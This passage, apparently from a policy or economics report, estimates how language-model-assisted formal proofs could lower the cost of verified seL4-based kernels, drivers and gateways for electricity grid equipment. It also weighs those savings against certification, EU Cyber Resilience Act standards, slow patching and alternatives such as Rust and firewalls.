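Companies' own estimates suggest large savings. The blockchain company Category Labs needed four person-weeks in July 2025 to prove that every transaction its system accepts can pay its fees. In *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, the company's engineers say they would not be surprised if agents could now do more than 95% of that proof, which would leave about one working day of human effort. That is a guess, and the proof covered a model of the rules, not the running code. But a gateway rule such as "never close a breaker without a valid command" is a similar kind of property, and proving it for a model of the application would be a sensible first step.

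Specifications can also take little work to write when an older version of the software exists. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes 1,276 translations from Rocq to Lean for which software generated the correctness statements. Theorem estimates that the verification would have taken people about 2.5 person-years. A gateway maker rewriting an old C parser in Rust could likewise prove that both versions give the same output for every message. This would preserve any mistakes in the old parser, but it would make the rewrite much less risky.

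### Joining the proofs

A gateway maker that used all this work would have a kernel proof in Isabelle, a Microkit proof from automatic solvers, parser proofs in Rocq and cryptography proofs in Lean. Each relies on its own model of the hardware, the programming language or the surrounding software. For example, the 123-library proofs assume that Linux handles a program's requests in certain ways. On seL4, other software would handle those requests, and nobody has proved that it behaves as the parser's proof assumes.

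The maker could connect the proofs with written arguments and tests, which is much cheaper than proving a single theorem but could leave mismatches between the proofs. It could instead prove everything in one framework, as Kaashoek and Zeldovich did for xv6. That used to mean discarding years of human work on existing proofs. If agents can redo routine proofs cheaply, starting again may become the cheaper choice for small devices. Experts would still have to design the framework and state what the whole gateway must do.

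## What cheaper proofs would change for utilities and equipment makers

An equipment maker that builds on seL4 pays nothing for the kernel's proof, because the code and the proofs are open source. Cheaper proofs lower its costs directly only if it wants a new kernel, a feature nobody has verified yet, or proofs about the software that runs on the kernel. The cost of a new kernel is the easiest of these to estimate.

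### The price of a new verified kernel

Klein and colleagues estimated in 2014 that a new kernel would take 8 person-years (py), 2 to design and write it and 6 to prove it correct. At their price of $127 per line, a kernel of seL4's size, about 8,700 lines, would cost $1.1 million. If language models save a fraction s of the proof work, the total falls to

2 + 6(1 − s) person-years,

and each person-year saved takes about $16 off the price per line.

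Tests by He and colleagues on seL4 theorems give two values for s. Their system proved theorems that account for 36.2% of the lines in the human proofs, and in their simulation of people and the model working together, the saving was 79.8%.

| Proof effort saved | Total effort | Price per line | Price of the kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 py | $127 | $1.1 million |
| 36.2% | 5.8 py | $92 | $800,000 |
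| 79.8% | 3.2 py | $51 | $440,000 |
| All | 2 py | $32 | $280,000 |

These are the study's own dollars, so the same work would cost more today.

The totals of 5.8 and 3.2 person-years are optimistic estimates from those tests, because both percentages measure only the writing of proof scripts, which is part of the work in the 6 person-years. If the 6 person-years already reflect help from Sledgehammer, which covers 15% of the lines, the language model adds only 21.2 percentage points, and the total is 6.7 person-years, or $107 per line.

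The xv6 proof suggests that much larger savings are possible. Adding its seven person-months to the two person-years for writing a kernel gives about 2.6 person-years, or roughly $41 per line. To match that, an equipment maker would need to hire people as skilled as the two who led the project.

These totals exclude the cost of running the models, which would be $270,000 to $550,000 for a project of seL4's size at Xu and colleagues' average price per proof. Running the models could therefore cost more than writing the kernel, even if the proofs needed no human work. A control device also needs the integrity and confidentiality proofs, which originally cost another $78 per line.

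### Reuse and volume

A proof costs the same however many devices contain the kernel. If it costs F and the maker sells N devices, it adds F/N to the cost of each. The 6 person-years of proof work for a new kernel cost about $830,000. The table shows the proof cost per unit for three devices, using sales figures chosen only for illustration.

| Device | Assumed sales | Proof cost per device | After a 79.8% saving |
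|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-market controller | 500,000 | $1.66 | $0.33 |
| Protection relay | 5,000 | $166 | $33 |
| Gateway in front of old equipment | 500 | $1,660 | $335 |

AI-assisted proofs would save the most per device for makers with small production runs, but those makers are the least likely to write their own kernel. If they use seL4, their fixed cost for the kernel (F) is zero unless they need a port or feature that nobody has verified.

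Porting seL4's proofs to other platforms is also getting cheaper without language models. When DARPA's PROVERS work on seL4 began, the proofs held for only 5 of the 29 supported platforms, one for each main architecture. Klein reports in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2025 Abstracts* (2025) that the verified share of Arm platforms rose from 13% to 90% within a year. The proofs also held for one newly added platform without any work by a proof engineer. A language model would therefore save little kernel proof work for a maker that picks a supported Arm board.

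Most of the savings on kernel proofs would therefore go to the agencies and companies that fund seL4. Equipment makers would benefit mainly by getting missing verified features sooner. For example, no verified configuration yet combines control over processor time with the security proofs, and the multicore proofs are not due until late 2028. For a relay maker planning a new product line, getting those proofs two years earlier could be worth more than any change in their price.

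The industry has called verified kernels affordable before. *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (Potts, Bourquin and colleagues, 2014), a paper from the defence company General Dynamics and seL4's developers, put the cost of verified software at $200 to $400 per line of critical code and concluded that "affordability is no longer a barrier to security". General Dynamics said it planned to put seL4 into products, as it had with earlier microkernels that ran on more than two billion devices.

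Twelve years later, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 is used across a wide range of sectors* lists a voice system for air traffic controllers, an operating system for connected devices, a design tool and several military demonstrations, but no utilities. The Foundation notes that many uses are not public, so some utilities may use seL4 without announcing it. But if the price of the kernel proof had been the main obstacle, a free and finished proof should have attracted more publicly known users.

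One explanation is that the kernel is only part of what a maker has to prove. Potts and colleagues expected a large system to need a verified kernel and a few verified components, totaling a few tens of thousands of lines. Suppose a device needs 30,000 verified lines and seL4 supplies 9,000 of them. At $200 to $400 per line, the other 21,000 would cost $4.2 million to $8.4 million, several times the price of a new kernel. The true figure may well be lower, because proof effort grows faster than code size, so small components should cost less per line than a kernel. Still, these components are where cheaper proofs could save a device maker serious money. The evidence for them is thinner, though, since models have yet to produce functional-correctness proofs of device software in bulk.

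### The costs that remain

Even a cheap proof of a driver can be expensive to set up, because it needs an accurate model of the hardware. At the 2026 seL4 Summit, Gus O'Hanley of Galois described verifying an Ethernet driver for a system already in use, on a tight schedule and budget. The team kept the existing C code and checked it with CN, a verification tool for C. To state what the driver should do, they needed a model of the network chip, which they worked out from Intel's datasheet. Another speaker, Liam Murphy of UNSW Sydney, warned that datasheets are often incorrect or incomplete. A language model can prove that a driver matches its datasheet even when the datasheet is wrong, so somebody still has to test the chip or obtain its design.

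Integration takes time because control equipment contains much old software. Scholl (2026), of the equipment maker ABB, describes protection and control products whose code several teams wrote over decades for different operating systems. Some of that code must respond within strict time limits. A maker can run it in a virtual machine on seL4, but then has to show that it still meets those limits.

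Certification requires additional work. Kry10 has written a manual for equipment makers who want to build certifiable safety systems on its operating system. Ihor Kuz, who presented the manual at the Summit, said isolation provides much of the assurance that a safety function will keep working. The designer must still protect that function from faulty inputs and outputs, such as a normal current reading from a broken sensor.

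Supporting a product can cost more than all the work that precedes it. Two engineers maintaining a product for 20 years amounts to 40 person-years, five times the estimate for a new verified kernel. They don't both need to be proof experts, but someone has to understand which changes affect the proofs. Stuart Card of the Trusted Computing Center of Excellence, which promotes verified software, has found no university curriculum designed specifically to train people for this work.

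Utilities also can't install a new kernel on most of the equipment they already own. If relays last 20 years and a utility replaces one-twentieth of them each year, verified relays that reach the market in 2028 will make up half the fleet in 2038, provided the utility buys no other kind. Kry10 (2024), in slides on using its system in infrastructure, concedes that adoption would require a "massive overhaul" down to the municipal level.

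Language models may lower some of these costs too. Agents can help move old code to a new platform, draft certification documents and write drivers. But makers that use unverified kernels get the same help, so the verified product becomes more competitive only through savings on the proofs themselves or on work that the proofs make unnecessary.

### Who would ask for a proof

The equipment maker chooses the kernel and pays for the engineering. The utility chooses among finished devices, and when one fails, the utility suffers and its customers lose power. None of the three sees all the costs and benefits.

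A simple calculation illustrates the problem. Suppose a verified kernel adds $100 to the price of a device that lasts 20 years, and a successful attack through the kernel would cause $1 million of damage. The extra $100 pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of such an attack by more than

100 / (20 × 1,000,000) = 1 in 200,000.

That threshold is low, and many substations would probably meet it. But nobody can measure such a small change in risk, and the maker gains nothing unless buyers will pay the extra $100. If most of the damage falls on the utility's customers, the utility may not want to pay.

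Insurers could make up for this by charging less for sites that use verified devices. But they usually set prices from past claims, and too few verified devices are in service to provide a useful record.

The organisers of a Summit panel on certification described a deadlock involving regulators. Companies won't invest in maturing the technology until there is a market, the market won't develop until regulators require the technology, and regulators won't require it until it is mature. Cheaper proofs could ease the first of these problems by letting more companies try verification without a guaranteed customer. They do less to supply the training, services and qualified practitioners that verification needs, and the organisers accept that regulators have legitimate concerns about requiring verification before these are mature enough.

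The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act may change the incentives more than any fall in proof costs. The Act sets security requirements for makers of connected hardware and software. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *ETSI Opened the Public Enquiry on 17 Draft CRA Product Standards* (2026), makers have had to report actively exploited flaws since 11 September 2026, starting with a notice within 24 hours. The main obligations begin on 11 December 2027. A flaw that used to be mostly the customer's problem now also takes up the maker's staff time and damages its reputation.

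Makers can also comply with the Act more easily by following one of the EU's harmonised standards, because authorities then presume that the product meets the corresponding legal requirements. June Andronick, who runs both Proofcraft and the seL4 Foundation, reports that the draft standard for operating systems originally did not mention formal verification. A maker that had proved its code free of memory errors would still have had to search for them with a source-code analysis tool. Andronick proposed accepting proofs of functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality as measures, and the drafters agreed to all three. Proofcraft sells such proofs, but the complaint about duplicated work seems fair.

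ETSI's *Essential cybersecurity requirements for operating systems* (2026), the April draft from the European standards body, lists formal verification alongside source-code analysis, testing and memory-safe languages, which prevent programs from reading or writing memory they shouldn't. A product's security profile determines which measures it needs. Under the draft, a proof counts towards compliance, but most makers are not obliged to have one. The 16 example uses range from a Bluetooth speaker to a data-centre server, and the closest to a control device is a remote door lock.

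The draft also sets strict conditions for using a proof. The maker has to prove all security-relevant parts of the product and list every assumption that needs checking on the running device. An operating system with a verified kernel and unverified drivers might not qualify. Cheaper proofs about drivers and system services could therefore help a product qualify when a cheaper kernel proof alone might not.

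The drafts can change, and as of August 2026 the EU had not yet published the reference to any of the Act's standards in its Official Journal, the step that gives them this legal effect. The 17 drafts also do not cover protection relays. A relay would probably come under the general standards for most connected products, even if its operating system had a standard of its own.

Utilities could create demand themselves by agreeing on what to buy. ENTSO-E's *Substation Gateway Cybersecurity Profile* (2025) is part of a recommendation that Europe's electricity transmission operators have proposed for buying substation gateways. It isn't binding, but a maker can more easily justify the cost of a proof if many utilities ask for the same thing.

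### How the forecast fares on three devices

For the mass-market controller, the kernel proof is cheap even without language models. The price of the processor matters more, because many low-cost microcontrollers lack a memory management unit, the hardware that seL4 uses to keep programs apart. If a suitable processor costs $2 more, the maker of 500,000 controllers pays an extra $1 million, which is more than it costs to prove a new kernel.

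Established competitors are another obstacle at high volumes. Nils Brand of the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE notes that more than 275 million cars run QNX, a commercial microkernel system without a proof like seL4's. A maker choosing QNX gets a long record of use and a supplier with many other customers, and saving $1.33 per controller on a proof would hardly outweigh those advantages.

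A verified kernel is easier to justify in the protection relay, because isolation might reduce the cost of updates. ABB has been evaluating a seL4 platform that runs protection functions beside less important services on the same hardware. Scholl describes a way to update those services without disturbing the certified functions, which should reduce recertification. The Cyber Resilience Act makes this approach more attractive because it requires timely updates over a product's long life.

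Suppose a relay maker issues two updates a year for 15 years, and recertifying the relay costs $100,000 each time. If isolation lets two-thirds of the updates skip recertification, the maker saves $2 million, or $400 per relay for 5,000 relays, which is more than the $166 for proving a new kernel. These figures are invented, and the saving depends on the certifier accepting the isolation argument. ABB has published no costs and announced no product based on this work, but its evaluation is the best sign so far that a large maker of grid equipment sees a use for seL4.

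The gateway avoids the slow replacement of old equipment. Trustworthy Systems' *Laot* describes a device that sits between the internet and the controller of a remote power station. The device checks incoming traffic, from the headers of network messages to the commands themselves, and passes on only valid maintenance commands. The controller stays as it is, which matters because its software may be too fragile to change and the utility may not have the source code.

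Laot relies on isolation for the parts its developers could not verify. An intruder who takes over the driver for the outside network can drop messages but can't send an invalid command to the controller. The device also signs outgoing measurements, so the driver can't alter them unnoticed. The developers thought verifying the Ethernet driver was not yet feasible when they designed Laot. Galois has since verified one for another system, so a new version of Laot might be able to use a verified driver.

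Cheaper proofs matter most for a device like this, because the filter is small, critical and specific to one market. If the filter has 5,000 lines and verification costs $200 per line, the proof costs $1 million, or $2,000 for each of 500 gateways. If models cut that cost by four-fifths, it falls to $400 per gateway. Laot already uses seL4, so the kernel adds nothing to this cost.

There is still little public evidence of demand. The Australian Department of Defence funded Laot, and an energy research centre in Alaska joined in October 2021 to test it. The project has posted no news since then, and no public record shows that a utility bought the device. Kry10 presented a poster called "OT Network Guard" at the 2026 Summit (OT, or operational technology, is the industry's term for control systems), so at least one company still sees a market for something similar. Britain's National Cyber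 Security Centre has worked on seL4 for ten years and helped build products with it, though its Summit abstract doesn't say whether any are for utilities.

### AI-enabled attacks and the alternatives to proof

AI gives utilities a new reason to want proofs. Alistair Woodman of the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation told the Summit that AI analysis of code had gone from producing mostly useless reports in early 2025 to uncovering critical vulnerabilities a year later. Attackers can use the same tools. Heiser points to critical vulnerabilities even in QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, three commercial systems built on small kernels called microkernels. One version of INTEGRITY had passed an EAL6+ security evaluation, but Klein and colleagues note that its isolation proof was about a handwritten model, which only an informal argument connected to the code.

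Slow patching makes this worse for control systems. NCSC Ireland's *Securing Operational Technology* explains that patches may need the equipment maker's approval and often take much longer than on office networks. The average number of known but unpatched flaws in a device equals the number found per year times the years each fix takes to arrive. If people find two flaws a year and each fix takes six months, an average of one is open at any time. If AI raises the discovery rate to six a year, the average rises to three. At that higher rate, a laptop that gets fixes within two weeks would average fewer than 0.3 open flaws. A proof is worth more where repairs are slow, because the flaws it prevents would have stayed open longer.

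The same tools also strengthen the case for buying an AI bug-finder. A maker can run one on its existing products this month, without a new kernel or hardware, and fix bugs before attackers find them. The hundreds of bugs found during Anthropic and Theorem's library project suggest how much such a search might find. Because a program has a finite number of bugs, searching thoroughly before release should also leave fewer for attackers. For products already on sale, a bug-finder is almost certainly a better first purchase than a move to a verified kernel.

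Memory-safe languages such as Rust are a closer rival for new products. Ordinary programmers can learn these languages, which rule out many of the errors that let intruders take over a program. But they don't protect the breaker logic from a flaw in an unverified C kernel, and a program without memory errors can still send the wrong command. A maker can also combine Rust with a verified kernel. MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the US Air Force have built satellite software in Rust on a seL4-based operating system, and DornerWorks is adding a way to run old programs on that system in a virtual machine and move them out one at a time. With the kernel proof free, a maker planning a redesign might reasonably spend its money on writing components in Rust and reserve new proofs for the few whose logic can damage equipment.

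Some utilities are already moving towards a different platform. SEAPATH, an open-source project, supplies Linux-based software for running the functions of many protection devices on shared computers. Red Hat (2025), which sells a version of Linux, promotes it as a way to replace hardware and software on separate schedules. TelcoNews UK describes a trial by the British grid operator NGET and the equipment maker GE Vernova that began in late 2022. Putting many functions on one computer makes isolation more important, because a flaw in the layer beneath them could affect them all. But such computers usually have many processor cores, and the verified versions of seL4 don't yet support that. Completing a multicore proof faster could let seL4 serve this market.

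Utilities could also spend their money on other security measures. The UK NCSC and partner agencies in several countries advise operators to strengthen the boundary around their control systems, limit the effects of a break-in, log all connections and plan how to isolate the systems in an emergency. NCSC New Zealand's *Advice for isolating vital systems* (2026) covers isolation in detail. These measures protect the equipment a utility already has, including devices that will never run a verified kernel. They also help against intruders who steal an operator's password and send valid commands, which a gateway like Laot would let through.

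A verified gateway could strengthen that boundary, but it would have to compete with ordinary ones. SEL, a maker of protective relays, sells a substation firewall that runs the open-source OPNsense software on hardware tested to relay standards. A utility with no firewall at a substation gains far more by installing this one than by waiting for a verified product. MITRE, a US research organisation, likewise puts formal verification at the "Leading" level in its list of protections for embedded devices, and suggests reusing already verified code to reduce the cost.

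The verified gateway makes the most sense for a site that already has these basic protections, where a forged command could destroy equipment or endanger people, and where a crew may need days to arrive with a patch. A remote power station could meet all three conditions. If several utilities with such sites ordered the same gateway, they could share the cost of proving its filter correct. If a language model also reduced that cost, the savings might determine whether anyone builds the gateway.
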